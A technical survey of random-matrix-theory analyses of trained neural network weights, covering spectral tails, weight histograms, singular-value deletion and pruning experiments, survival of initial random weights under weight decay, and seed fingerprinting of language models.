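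The standard estimate of α can also fall in the range that Martin and Mahoney regard as typical. For the k largest eigenvalues of an exactly exponential spectrum, it gives

α = 1 + 2r₀/(k − 1)

With r₀ = 30, a tail of 21 eigenvalues gives α = 4, one of 31 gives 3 and one of 61 gives 2, so the measured exponent depends only on where the fit begins. The usual way of choosing that point does not solve the problem, because the largest gap between the exponential spectrum and the fitted power law is about 0.15 whatever the tail's length. Detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% level would take about 50 independent eigenvalues.

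The range a tail covers grows slowly with the number of eigenvalues in it. If a tail of k eigenvalues follows a power law, the largest is typically about k^(1/(α−1)) times the smallest. With α = 3, a tail of 100 eigenvalues covers a factor of about 10, and covering a factor of 100 would take about 10,000 eigenvalues, more than many layers have in total. Over a range as short as a factor of 10, alternatives to a power law can fit just as well.

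The weights decayed exponentially, but Guth and colleagues found that the variances of the activations fell roughly as 1/r. A layer with power-law inputs therefore need not have power-law weights. However, their evidence comes from image classifiers, and the whitening test used fixed spatial filters. Repeating the test on several language models trained from different random starts would be more informative, with the covariance estimated from one group of models and tested on another.

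### Weight histograms in language models

The spectrum does not determine whether individual weights are Gaussian. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), a study by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracked the weights of Pythia language models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps.

The histograms started Gaussian. Those for the attention matrices that produce queries, keys and values changed fairly suddenly to a logistic shape at around step 20,000 of about 140,000. In the layers between attention blocks, the change began within the first few thousand steps. A logistic distribution is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In a matrix of a million weights, about 230 would be more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with fewer than one for a Gaussian.

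The attention output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, stayed mostly Gaussian and had smaller outliers. Their spectra also differed from those of the other matrices. Conjecture does not know why. A description that works for one type of matrix in a model may therefore fail for another.

No standard distribution fitted the other matrices exactly. Most of the weights looked Gaussian, but the most extreme ones were larger than even a logistic distribution predicts. A power law never fitted well. A Student-t distribution, which has a bell-shaped centre and power-law tails, is another candidate for weights like these.

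A logistic distribution of weights does not by itself explain a long spectral tail. A large matrix of independent logistic entries would still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as would one of independent Student-t entries with more than four degrees of freedom. In a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a single weight would have to be about 32 standard deviations in size to produce an outlier in the spectrum.

A logistic histogram does not rule out correlated Gaussian weights either. In such a model, columns can have different variances, and a histogram of the whole matrix mixes them. If half the columns had about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the other half, the average fourth power of the weights, divided by their squared variance, would match that of a logistic distribution. The Pythia histograms also combine queries, keys and values, which may differ in scale. Rescaling each row and column to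 the same variance before plotting would show how much of the logistic shape comes from this mixing.

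## Whether the random-looking part of a trained matrix carries information

Thamm and colleagues use random matrix theory as a "zero information hypothesis". Where a trained matrix matches the theory's predictions for random numbers, they assume it contains nothing the network has learned. They therefore conclude that most of each weight matrix in their image classifiers holds no relevant information. A more direct test is to delete the random-looking part and measure how much worse the network becomes.

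### What deleting a singular value changes

Any weight matrix is a sum of outer products, W = Σᵣ νᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ, with one term for each singular value νᵣ and its two singular vectors. Setting νᵣ to zero removes that term and leaves the others as they were. For an input x, the layer's output then changes by

νᵣ · (vᵣ·x) · uᵣ

The damage therefore depends on νᵣ, how strongly the inputs point along vᵣ, and how sensitive the later layers are to uᵣ. If the inputs are ten times larger along one direction than along a typical one, deleting a singular value of 0.3 there changes the output three times as much as deleting a value of 1 elsewhere.

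Researchers usually delete singular values in groups of equal number, but these groups account for very unequal shares of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm even before training. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest 10% of the singular values of a square random matrix account for about 31% of it, and the smallest 10% for less than 0.1%. Deleting the largest values should therefore do the most damage even in a layer that has learned nothing. A deletion experiment is more informative when a group of small values matters more than a group of larger ones, or when a trained layer responds differently from a random one.

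### Image classifiers trained on true and false labels

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the fully connected network's first layer, the singular vectors looked random for singular values up to 2.3 but not above. That threshold is close to the top of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur range, which is about 2. About 14% of the singular values were above 2.3.

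They then deleted singular values one layer at a time, starting with the smallest. In a convolutional layer trained on correct labels, they could delete about 90% of them before accuracy on the training images fell sharply. Accuracy on new images also depended on the largest values, both in this network and in the layers they tested from the published AlexNet and VGG19 models.

But when they shuffled all the labels, which forced the network to memorise arbitrary answers, training accuracy fell sharply once they had deleted more than 30% of the singular values in the same convolutional layer. The network had stored much of what it memorised in singular values of intermediate size, whose singular vectors still passed the test for randomness. This is a counterexample to the zero information hypothesis. Testing on new images would not have revealed it, because memorising false labels doesn't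 help the network classify new images.

Deleting this memorised material can improve a network. With 40% of the labels shuffled, Staats and colleagues raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5% by deleting about 90% of the singular values. They also shrank the outlying singular values, because a random bulk pushes them upwards. Deleting and shrinking together raised accuracy by up to 6%. They used 2,000 held-out images to choose how much to delete, rather than relying on the Marchenko–Pastur edge alone.

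Information and noise do not always separate so clearly. When they trained networks for much longer than was needed to fit the training images, test accuracy fell after fewer deletions, without rising first. They think information and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum. Filtering VGG19 did not improve its accuracy on new images either.

### Which transformer matrices leave the random range

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, the same group (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) reached a different conclusion about language models after examining BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each block of these models has attention matrices, an up-projection, which expands a token's representation into a wider layer, and a down-projection, which narrows it again. Llama also has a gate-projection, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection. The table shows where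 they found outliers in the tenth block.

| Matrix | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Above the range | Above |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
| Attention output | None of note | None of note |
| Up-projection | Above and below | Above and below |
| Gate-projection | Not present | Above and below |
| Down-projection | Above and below | None below |

BERT's up-projection also had singular values both above and below the Marchenko–Pastur range. A square matrix can't have any below the range, because its range starts at zero. In a matrix four times as long as it is wide, like the up-projections of BERT and Pythia, the lower edge is a third of the upper one, and training can push singular values below it.

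Deeper blocks had more outliers. In Pythia's twentieth block, the value matrix developed strong outliers only late in training, while the attention output matrix stayed close to the random curve apart from the effects of weight decay. This agrees with Conjecture's finding that the weights in Pythia's attention output matrices stay mostly Gaussian. Staats and colleagues refitted the variance of the random curve for each matrix, partly because weight decay had shrunk some of Llama's matrices considerably.

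To check whether the outliers reflect the data, they computed the covariance of each layer's inputs on ordinary text and found its principal directions. For each singular vector of the weights, they recorded its largest cosine with any of these directions. A random vector in BERT's 768 dimensions would score about 0.12. The up-projection's outliers, both large and small, scored above 0.5, while vectors inside the random range scored considerably lower. Llama's query matrix had a similar pattern at the upper end, but Pythia's attention output matrix in block 10 had no notable overlap anywhere.

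This is good evidence that training shaped the outlying directions, since each gradient step adds multiples of the layer's inputs to the rows of the matrix. It is weaker evidence that the network needs those directions, because the score counts all principal directions equally, and a singular vector can score highly by matching one along which the inputs barely vary.

The overlap also developed at different times at the two ends of the spectrum. In Pythia's tenth block, the vectors with large singular values overlapped with the data within 1,000 steps in every type of matrix, though the attention output matrix later lost this overlap. In the up- and down-projections, the vectors with the smallest singular values developed overlap only in the later stages of the 143,000-step run. In block 15, those of the down-projection had still not developed it by the end.

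### Deleting one tenth of the spectrum at a time

Next, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size. They deleted one group from every matrix of a given type and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

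Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank gradually as the deleted values got smaller. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

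Part of this damage comes from the shape of the matrices. In a random matrix with a four-to-one shape, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm, roughly 40 times its share in a square matrix. But the middle tenths are larger still, and deleting them does less damage, so size cannot explain the difference. The smallest singular values must correspond to directions in which the inputs are unusually strong or to which the later layers are unusually sensitive.

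Staats and colleagues suggest that training can encode a feature by shrinking a direction's singular value relative to the others. This is possible in rectangular matrices, where every singular value starts well above zero, but many singular values of a square matrix start close to zero and have little room to shrink. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how a smaller singular value can carry more information than a larger one. It also reports that deleting the values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than deleting values inside it. The random-looking middle of the spectrum thus seems to matter least, as the earlier view predicted, but small singular values can no longer be assumed to be unimportant.

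### Deletion before and after fine-tuning

Deleting small components can also improve a language model. Sharma and colleagues introduced a method for this, LASER, in 2023. According to *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), LASER removes the smaller singular values from selected matrices and raises accuracy on some tasks without further training. The effect depends heavily on which matrix is chosen. LASER tests matrices one by one on the full data set and keeps the best deletions, so its gains show that some small components harm performance on a given task, not that small components are generally useless.

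Sreeram and colleagues replaced most of this search with a calculation. The rate at which the loss changes with a singular value is

∂L/∂νᵣ = uᵣᵀ · (∂L/∂W) · vᵣ

If the gradient of the loss with respect to a singular value is positive, reducing that value lowers the loss. They found that these gradients identify the matrices worth reducing, and that only a small subset needs inspecting. At a minimum of the pretraining loss, the gradients would be zero on the pretraining data, so gains from reducing matrices probably reflect a difference between that data and the new task.

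Other work had found that small singular values are essential. Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to whether the models were fine-tuned before compression. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned theirs first, while Sharma and colleagues did not fine-tune at all. To test this, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and deleted one tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings.

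- When they deleted the smallest tenth first and then fine-tuned, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five training runs.
- When they fine-tuned first and then deleted the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply.
- Deleting the largest tenth did severe damage in either order.

According to the final version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

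Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because a network that loses its small components before fine-tuning can adapt to the loss, while one that loses them afterwards cannot. The same result could therefore appear if the small components mattered all along but were easy to replace. Fine-tuning the second network again after the removal, for the same number of steps, would help separate the two explanations. The Pythia results also show that small singular values can matter in a model not fine-tuned for a particular task.

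A small undated project, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, ran deletion tests on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. The smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning and became less important with longer training. If this holds more widely, the result of a deletion test depends on how long the model was fine-tuned.

Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning a model after alignment training, which teaches it to behave as its developers intend, could erase that training. They suggest that LASER may even improve performance by undoing some of it, since alignment can make a model worse at certain tasks. Both ideas are speculative, because results from a BERT model that answers reading questions are weak evidence about where a chat model's refusals are stored, and their location can't be inferred from the size of a singular value.

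### Pruning with a Marchenko–Pastur threshold

Several methods treat a trained matrix as a learned signal plus independent random noise and keep only the singular values above the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compared two ways of finding this edge. One fits the noise level to the middle 60% of the singular values and adds a margin for chance fluctuations at the edge. The other smooths the whole spectrum and fits the Marchenko–Pastur curve by least squares. In the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the first method kept 226 of 1,024 singular values and the second kept 260. The two methods generally led to similar accuracy.

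Nishikawa and colleagues judge a threshold by estimating how closely the retained singular vectors match those of the underlying signal. The estimate works well on artificial matrices, where they add a known signal to noise. For a signal of strength 3, the formula gave a squared cosine of 0.939, and the measured value was 0.940. In a trained network the true signal is unknown, and the formula assumes that everything else is independent noise, so a high score cannot confirm that the bulk carries no information.

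Their deletion results are mixed. A compressed LeNet kept 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 69% fewer parameters, while a competing method reached 72.6% with 32% fewer. But in a network trained on handwritten digits, deleting the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%. This more than tripled the error rate, so the singular values presumed to be noise were useful for classifying digits.

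In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (2026), Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues use the edge more cautiously. In one vision transformer, they found a matrix with 99.7% of its spectrum in the bulk and an almost perfect fit, and another with 73% in the bulk and a poor fit. Their main method uses the fit to decide how much to prune each layer, deletes more weights than needed, and then restores the most useful ones. At low levels of pruning, it deletes only the smallest weights. The table compares its ImageNet accuracy with that of two simpler methods. The unpruned network reached 85.11%.

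| Weights removed | Smallest weights deleted | Part below the edge reduced directly | Fit, deletion and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84.46% | 84.55% | 84.64% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 78.01% |

The spectral edge helps when pruning is heavy, but at 70% the larger gain comes from choosing which weights to restore. Berlyand and colleagues say they do not regard every direction below the edge as noise, and they describe the signal-plus-noise model as a modelling device. They also fine-tuned for an epoch in each round of pruning, so their results show how well a network performs without the deleted weights once it has adapted. That is what matters for compression, but the results can't show whether the original network was using those weights.

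Their theory makes the missing condition explicit. Let R be the deleted part of a matrix, x the input to the layer, and L a limit on how much the later layers can amplify a change. The predicted class stays the same if its score leads the runner-up by more than

2 · L · max|Rx|

where max|Rx| is the largest change in any of the layer's outputs. This condition depends on the actual inputs and the rest of the network. To get a guarantee from random-matrix theory, Berlyand and colleagues assume that R is Gaussian and independent of both. If the later layers have adapted to R during training, that assumption fails.

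They also prove, under similar assumptions, that weight decay eliminates a harmless random component by the end of training, because the decay keeps shrinking it and fitting the data does nothing to preserve it. If each step multiplies the component by 0.99997, about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. A large random bulk that survives much longer than this would need another explanation, such as fresh gradient noise or some use to the network.

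The magnitude of an individual connection is also an unreliable guide to how useful it is. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, measured how virtual weights, the effective connections between parts of a transformer in different layers, affect the training loss. Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every magnitude. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, or about 1% in perplexity.

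### Used without being learned

Deleting part of a matrix can greatly reduce accuracy even if training put no information into that part. A random matrix can pass on most of what is in its input, and later layers can learn to work with the result. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this by training two CIFAR-10 networks with four hidden layers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one reached 46%, far above the 10% expected from guessing.

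They then deleted singular values from the first two layers until 80% of their sum was gone. The normal network kept 50% accuracy, while the partly frozen one fell to chance. Its first two layers had learned nothing, but the later layers depended on them. In a random 512 × 512 matrix, deleting 80% of the sum leaves only about 49 directions if the smallest values go first. Random singular vectors are unrelated to the data, so the useful signal is spread over all 512 directions, and the later layers had learned to use all of it. In the normal network, training had concentrated the signal in a few strong directions, which the deletion left in place.

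Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values in the hidden layers of a lazily trained network also significantly reduced its accuracy, while the same deletion barely affected a normally trained network. Lazy training changes the weights only slightly, so even a modest deletion can change the output as much as training did.

A harmless deletion is also hard to interpret, because it shows only that the network can do without that part on the data tested, with everything else left in place. If two directions carry the same information, it is lost only when both are deleted, so removing one tenth of the spectrum at a time can miss such duplicates. The test data matter too, as the memorised labels showed. Average perplexity on books would hardly change if the network lost a few rare facts.

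Restoring a component's starting values can show whether the network merely uses that component or also learned it during training. If restoring a layer's starting values lowers accuracy, the network relies on a change that training made, however random the layer looks. In the partly frozen network, restoring the first two layers would change nothing because they never moved, even though deleting most of their singular values severely damaged the network. The same test is possible for Pythia, whose checkpoints go back to the first step. It would show whether the modest effect of deleting the bulk of its matrices comes from losing learned information or from later layers having adapted to the original random numbers.

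## Whether the original random draw can still be read from a trained network

A trained network can contain clear traces of its random starting weights even when nobody could recover those weights from it. One way to look for traces is to treat two matrices as long lists of entries and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Independent random matrices with a million entries have cosines of about 0.001 by chance, so a cosine of 0.05 between a trained matrix and a candidate starting matrix would identify the start almost beyond doubt. But it would hardly help someone who had only the trained matrix to recover the start, which would account for 0.25% of the sum of the trained matrix's squared entries.

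### Neurons that keep their relative positions

The best evidence for recovery comes from the scattering networks of Guth and colleagues, the image classifiers with fixed spatial filters that fit the rainbow model fairly well. They took a network with seven hidden layers and found the principal directions e₁, e₂, … of a layer's weight covariance at the end of training on CIFAR-10. They then projected every neuron's weights onto these fixed directions at each stage of training. For direction r, this gives a list with one number per neuron:

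uᵣ(t) = (w₁(t)·eᵣ, w₂(t)·eᵣ, …, wₙ(t)·eᵣ)

They compared each list with its starting version using an amplification ratio aᵣ and a cosine similarity cᵣ:

aᵣ(t) = ‖uᵣ(t)‖ / ‖uᵣ(0)‖

cᵣ(t) = uᵣ(t)·uᵣ(0) / (‖uᵣ(t)‖ ‖uᵣ(0)‖)

The value a measures how much training has stretched the layer's weights along direction r, and c shows whether the neurons have kept their positions relative to one another. If three neurons start with projections of 0.5, −1 and 2 and end with 1.5, −3 and 6, then a is 3 and c is 1.

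In the fourth layer, with lists of 512 numbers, training stretched the leading directions first. The cosines stayed of order 1, and Guth and colleagues call the drop small for vectors of that length. Individual neurons moved along almost straight lines, and the other layers behaved similarly. The trained matrix is then approximately

W(t) ≈ W(0) · Ĉ(t)^(1/2)

where Ĉ(t) has the fixed directions eᵣ and the variances aᵣ(t)². Multiplying by the inverse square root of Ĉ undoes the stretching, so whitening the trained weights practically recovers the starting ones.

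The higher the cosine, the more exact the recovery. Unrelated lists of 512 numbers typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.7 would show that the layer had kept a trace of its starting weights. But at 0.7 about half of the list's squared length would be new, and at 0.9 19% would still be new.

Comparing the trained weights with the starting weights also helps show whether training added a new signal or stretched what was already there, which the trained matrix alone cannot show. Suppose the variance along one direction becomes ten times larger. Training could have added a learned signal c · uvᵀ with c = 3, where u is unrelated to the starting weights, or it could have stretched the starting weights themselves. The amplification ratio is about 3.2 either way, but the cosine is about 0.32 in the first case and 1 in the second. The measurements favour stretching,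 at least in these networks. In the one-step model of Ba and colleagues, by contrast, each neuron moves in proportion to its output weight, which is unrelated to its initial incoming weights, so a strong signal would give the lower cosine.

### Resetting a layer to its first values

An older experiment tests whether a trained network still works when one layer is returned to its original weights. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer replaced one layer's trained weights with either that layer's starting values or a new random draw, leaving the other layers as they were and not retraining the network. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applied the method to other networks, reports that they found the later layers of common image classifiers had moved a long way from their starting weights. The classifiers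 still worked after a reset to those weights, so a large change in a layer's weights is not always necessary for the network to work.

Comparing the two replacements can show whether a trained network still depends on its initial draw. If training stretches a layer's starting weights threefold along some direction, then after a reset to the original values, an input along that direction produces the same pattern of neuron totals at a third of the strength. A new draw produces an unrelated pattern that the next layer is not adapted to. A network that still works with the original values but not with new ones is therefore still using its particular draw. If it works with both, it can probably do without the layer.

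The outcome can also differ between networks with the same architecture, as it did in the replacement tests of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

### How much of the start weight decay leaves

AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, which is why practitioners call it "decoupled". With learning rate ηₜ, decay λ and rescaled gradient gₜ, one step is

Wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) · Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜgₜ

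Putting each step into the next gives the formula that Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*:

W_T = [Πₜ (1 − ηₜλ)] · W₀ − Σₜ [Πₛ>ₜ (1 − ηₛλ)] · ηₜgₜ

The first product runs over all T steps and the second over the steps after t. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, the first product is about e⁻³ after 100,000 steps, which leaves 5% of the start. (If the penalty is part of the loss instead, Adam rescales its gradient along with the rest, and the starting weights no longer share a common factor.)

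In practice the learning rate falls during training. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) shows that the product then depends approximately on the average learning rate. It describes a cosine-shaped fall to 10% of the peak as the standard schedule for language models, and 0.1 as the typical weight decay. The table applies the paper's approximation to a peak rate of 0.0003, ignoring the short warm-up.

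| Learning rate | Average, relative to peak | Start left after 100,000 steps | Length of run that leaves 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 5% | 154,000 steps |
| Cosine fall to 10% | 55% | 19% | 279,000 steps |
| Linear fall to zero | 50% | 22% | 307,000 steps |

Rules for scaling up a model also affect how much of the initial weights survives. Under μP, wider models use lower learning rates. If a model is eight times as wide and its learning rate is an eighth as large, 100,000 steps at a constant rate shrink the initial weights' contribution to 69% of its original size instead of 5%, unless its developers raise the weight decay. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), Wang and Aitchison describe AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates and recommend raising the decay in proportion to width. They also recommend dividing the decay by K when training on K times as much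 data, so a longer run would erase no more of the initial weights than a short one.

Bordt and colleagues calculated the effect of weight decay in three language models. In a model with 124 million parameters, a noticeable part of the starting weights remained at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to practically nothing by the end. The same was true of the updates from the first 10% in Llama 3 405B, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1. The starting weights are older than any update, so they must have decayed at least as far.

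The initial weights become hard to read from a trained matrix only when the updates outweigh what remains of them. Shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the matrix's cosine similarity with its initial values unchanged, so these percentages do not directly measure how readable the initial weights are. If the trained matrix has the same norm as the initial one and the updates are unrelated to the initial weights, a remainder of 5% gives a cosine of 0.05, which is enough to identify the original draw but not to recover its values.

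The updates may also be related to the start, because each gradient depends on the current weights. Suppose the gradient pushes a weight away from zero in proportion to the weight's size, just enough to balance the decay, so the weight never changes. By the formula, 5% of its final value comes from the start and 95% from the updates, even though the updates only replaced what the decay removed. The kind of stretching that Guth and colleagues observed can preserve the draw in this way. Bergsma and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues both note that early weights or updates can still influence later ones, which the decay factors leave out.

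The starting weights would still influence the trained network even if they decayed completely. By the symmetry argument used for the 13-parameter model, relabelling the neurons at the start relabels them in the trained network, so the starting weights help determine which neuron ends up doing what. This does not mean that the original numbers could be recovered from the neurons' roles alone.

### Whether weights keep their signs

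Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, measured the share of weights whose sign differed from their starting sign. If the trained weights were unrelated to the starting ones, this share would be about half. In a 12-block transformer trained for 5,000 steps on an artificial next-token task, it rose early on but typically stayed well below half. If the starting and trained weights are jointly Gaussian with correlation c, the share is arccos(c)/π, which is a third when c is 0.5 and 48% when c is 0.05.

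Their explanation is that training steps are small, so a weight must pass close to zero to change sign. They count a flip only when a weight moves from at least a distance ρ on one side of zero to at least ρ on the other. Let h be the probability that a weight comes close to zero after first being at least ρ away, and g an upper bound on the probability that it returns after leaving. If no single step is large enough to jump across the region near zero, the probability of k or more flips is at most h · g^(k−1).

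They also trained language models with 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters, and the estimated share of weights that flipped sign at least once fell by nearly a factor of ten as size increased. They infer that very large models keep their signs especially well. But each run lasted only 1,000 steps, and its weight decay of 0.01 shrank the starting values by just 0.3%. Over 1,000 steps, random steps of 0.0003, their learning rate, would move a weight by about 0.01, half the standard deviation of the starting weights. Over 100,000 steps, they would move it by about 0.1 without decay. With a decay of 0.1, a starting value of 0.02 would shrink to 0.001 over those 100,000 steps, and a few random steps could then change its sign.

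Sakai and Ichikawa found that the weight signs in trained models such as TinyLlama have nearly the same spectrum as random signs. We would expect this if the models had kept their original signs, but also if training had replaced them with new random ones. Measuring the cosine similarity between the first and last checkpoints of a Pythia model would test more directly whether the original draw survives a full training run.

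A developer can also deliberately make a network's starting signs easier to read after training. Sakai and Ichikawa gave small transformers a starting sign pattern with a simple structure, kept the starting weights away from zero and penalised small weights early in training. The trained signs kept this structure, and with suitable settings perplexity rose by only about one point.

### Telling which seed a language model started from

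Software generates the starting weights from a single number, the random seed, so anyone with the seed and the code can reproduce the draw. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed identifying language models by biases that come from this draw. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains how these biases arise and tests how long they last.

An untrained transformer given random tokens predicts some next tokens more often than others. With one random seed, a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens ranked the same token first for 10.2% of random sequences. With another seed, it favoured a different token.

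The bias starts with ReLU, which never gives a negative output, so its outputs for unrelated inputs share a positive average. The next random matrix maps this shared part to a direction that depends on the draw. Attention then averages over many tokens, which shrinks the differences between them but not the part they share. In a simplified model, the average cosine between the representations of unrelated sequences rose from 0.31 after a ReLU layer to 0.98 after averaging over 128 tokens.

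To test whether two models share a start, Li and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Give both models the same random inputs and record the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. List the dimensions with the highest average output in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these dimensions, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' outputs across the inputs.
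4. Test whether the correlations are higher than those from two matrices of independent Gaussian numbers.

Li and colleagues trained four 12-layer models from different seeds on the same set of about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. The table gives the p-values from comparing each trained model with its own initial weights and with the initial weights of one of the other models. They count a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

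| Seed of the trained model | Own start | Another start |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.00000002 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.000007 | 0.43 |
| 1000 | 0.0006 | 0.39 |
| 2000 | 0.0000000004 | 0.035 |

The data and their order were identical, so the difference must come from the starting weights. Four earlier identification methods could not distinguish these seeds.

This is good evidence that a faint trace survives. In a related measurement, the correlations between a model and its start were small and overlapped with those for an unrelated start, so a clear result requires many dimensions. The test also needs a candidate start, or another model trained from that start, and cannot reconstruct the original numbers. Searching a long list of seeds would be harder than checking one, because some unrelated seeds could match by chance. If the p-values are accurate, about six in 10,000 unrelated seeds would match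 the third model in the table as well as its true start does. The fourth model's true start would still be a clear match.

For larger models the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with five models that other developers had made by training it further on up to 500 billion tokens, and all five matched. But these models inherited Llama's trained weights, so the matches do not show that any of its random starting structure survived. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Tong and colleagues warn that detection after fine-tuning is considerably easier.

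Generated text can also reveal differences between training runs. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes subtle statistical patterns in a model's text to its training history. In its training setup, however, the seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so telling two seeds apart by their text does not show that the starting weights caused the difference.

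## Whether wider networks stay closer to Gaussian

Findings about width seem to conflict, mostly because they concern different quantities and different rules for setting the learning rate. In lazy theory, weights move less as a network gets wider, so Gaussian starting weights should stay Gaussian. Guth and colleagues found that Gaussian copies of their scattering networks were closer to the originals when the networks were wider. But Hirst and Ramgoolam found that the trained weights of their wider networks fitted Gaussian models less well.

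### One network at four widths

Hirst and Ramgoolam trained networks with two hidden layers of equal width n on handwritten digits and studied the n × n matrix between the layers. They did 1,000 runs at each width, starting from Gaussian weights of variance 1/n and keeping the other settings from their earlier experiments. The last column of the table shows which linear or quadratic invariant moved furthest from its starting value, measured in standard errors.

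| Width | Accuracy | Standard error (percentage points) | Invariant that moved furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.9% | 0.23 | ΣWᵢⱼ² |
| 40 | 96.7% | 0.01 | ΣWᵢⱼ² |
| 160 | 97.8% | 0.01 | (ΣWᵢⱼ)² |
| 640 | 98.0% | 0.22 | (ΣWᵢⱼ)² |

The deviations from the initial distribution grew with width. They seemed to settle during training in the narrower networks but were still changing after 50 epochs in the wider ones. The Wasserstein distance from the initial Gaussian also grew with width, without levelling off in the widest networks. The final distances were about evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so Hirst and Ramgoolam suggest that the distance follows a power law in the width, but they do not give an exponent.

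The 13-parameter model also became less accurate. Its predictions were by far the worst for the sums of cubed and fourth-power entries, ΣWᵢⱼ³ and ΣWᵢⱼ⁴, while some other invariants still fitted well at every width. Hirst and Ramgoolam therefore expect that a limited extension with terms for these sums would be enough. Both sums depend only on the histogram of the entries, so the clearest misfit is in the histogram's shape, not in how the weights are arranged.

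The standard error at width 640 is suspiciously large. Over 1,000 runs, it implies a standard deviation in accuracy of about 7 percentage points between networks, compared with about 0.3 at widths 40 and 160. If the figure is correct, a few of the widest networks probably failed to train. Six networks with 10% accuracy would be enough to explain it. If those networks also had extreme weights, they could strongly affect the average cubes and fourth powers.

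### How matrix size affects the tests

The squared Wasserstein distance adds up the changes in all n² entries. Suppose training raises every entry's standard deviation by the same fraction r. Each standard deviation starts at 1/√n, so the squared distance is

n² · (r/√n)² = n · r²

If each entry changed by the same proportion at every width, going from width 10 to width 640 would multiply the squared distance by 64. If each standard deviation rose by the same absolute amount, the squared distance would be 4,096 times as large. A power law is therefore unsurprising. The exponent matters more, because only a value above 1 for the squared distance would show that entries changed proportionally more in wider networks.

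The tests based on standard errors also become more sensitive with width. If every weight's variance rises by 1%, ΣWᵢⱼ² moves by about 2 standard errors at width 10 and 143 at width 640. If every weight's mean shifts by 1% of its starting standard deviation, (ΣWᵢⱼ)² moves by about 0.2 standard errors at width 10 and about 900 at width 640. This could explain why (ΣWᵢⱼ)² overtook ΣWᵢⱼ² in the wider networks.

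The fourth-power test has the same problem. If the entries were independent and followed a logistic distribution at every width, the histogram would keep the same shape, but the 13-parameter model's prediction for ΣWᵢⱼ⁴ would be wrong by about 0.5 standard deviations at width 10 and about 30 at width 640.

Meanwhile, that shape would affect the network less as width increased. A neuron adds up n weighted inputs, and by the central limit theorem the total becomes more Gaussian as n grows. With logistic weights and inputs of equal size, the average fourth power of the total is 4% above the Gaussian value at width 10 and only 0.06% above it at width 640. Replacing the weights with Gaussian ones would therefore make less difference in the wider network, even though a statistical test could distinguish the two more easily. So the results of Guth and colleagues and of Hirst and Ramgoolam can both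 be right. The argument fails when the weights within a neuron depend strongly on one another, as they do in an edge filter.

### What the learning rate does at greater width

Hirst and Ramgoolam used the same learning rate, 0.01, at every width. Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, which is 3% of a weight's typical starting size at width 10 and 25% at width 640. If the step is close to rank one, its spectral norm is about 0.01 times the width, or 0.1 at width 10 and 6.4 at width 640. The starting matrix has a spectral norm of about 2, so in the widest network the first step's spectral norm could be about three times as large.

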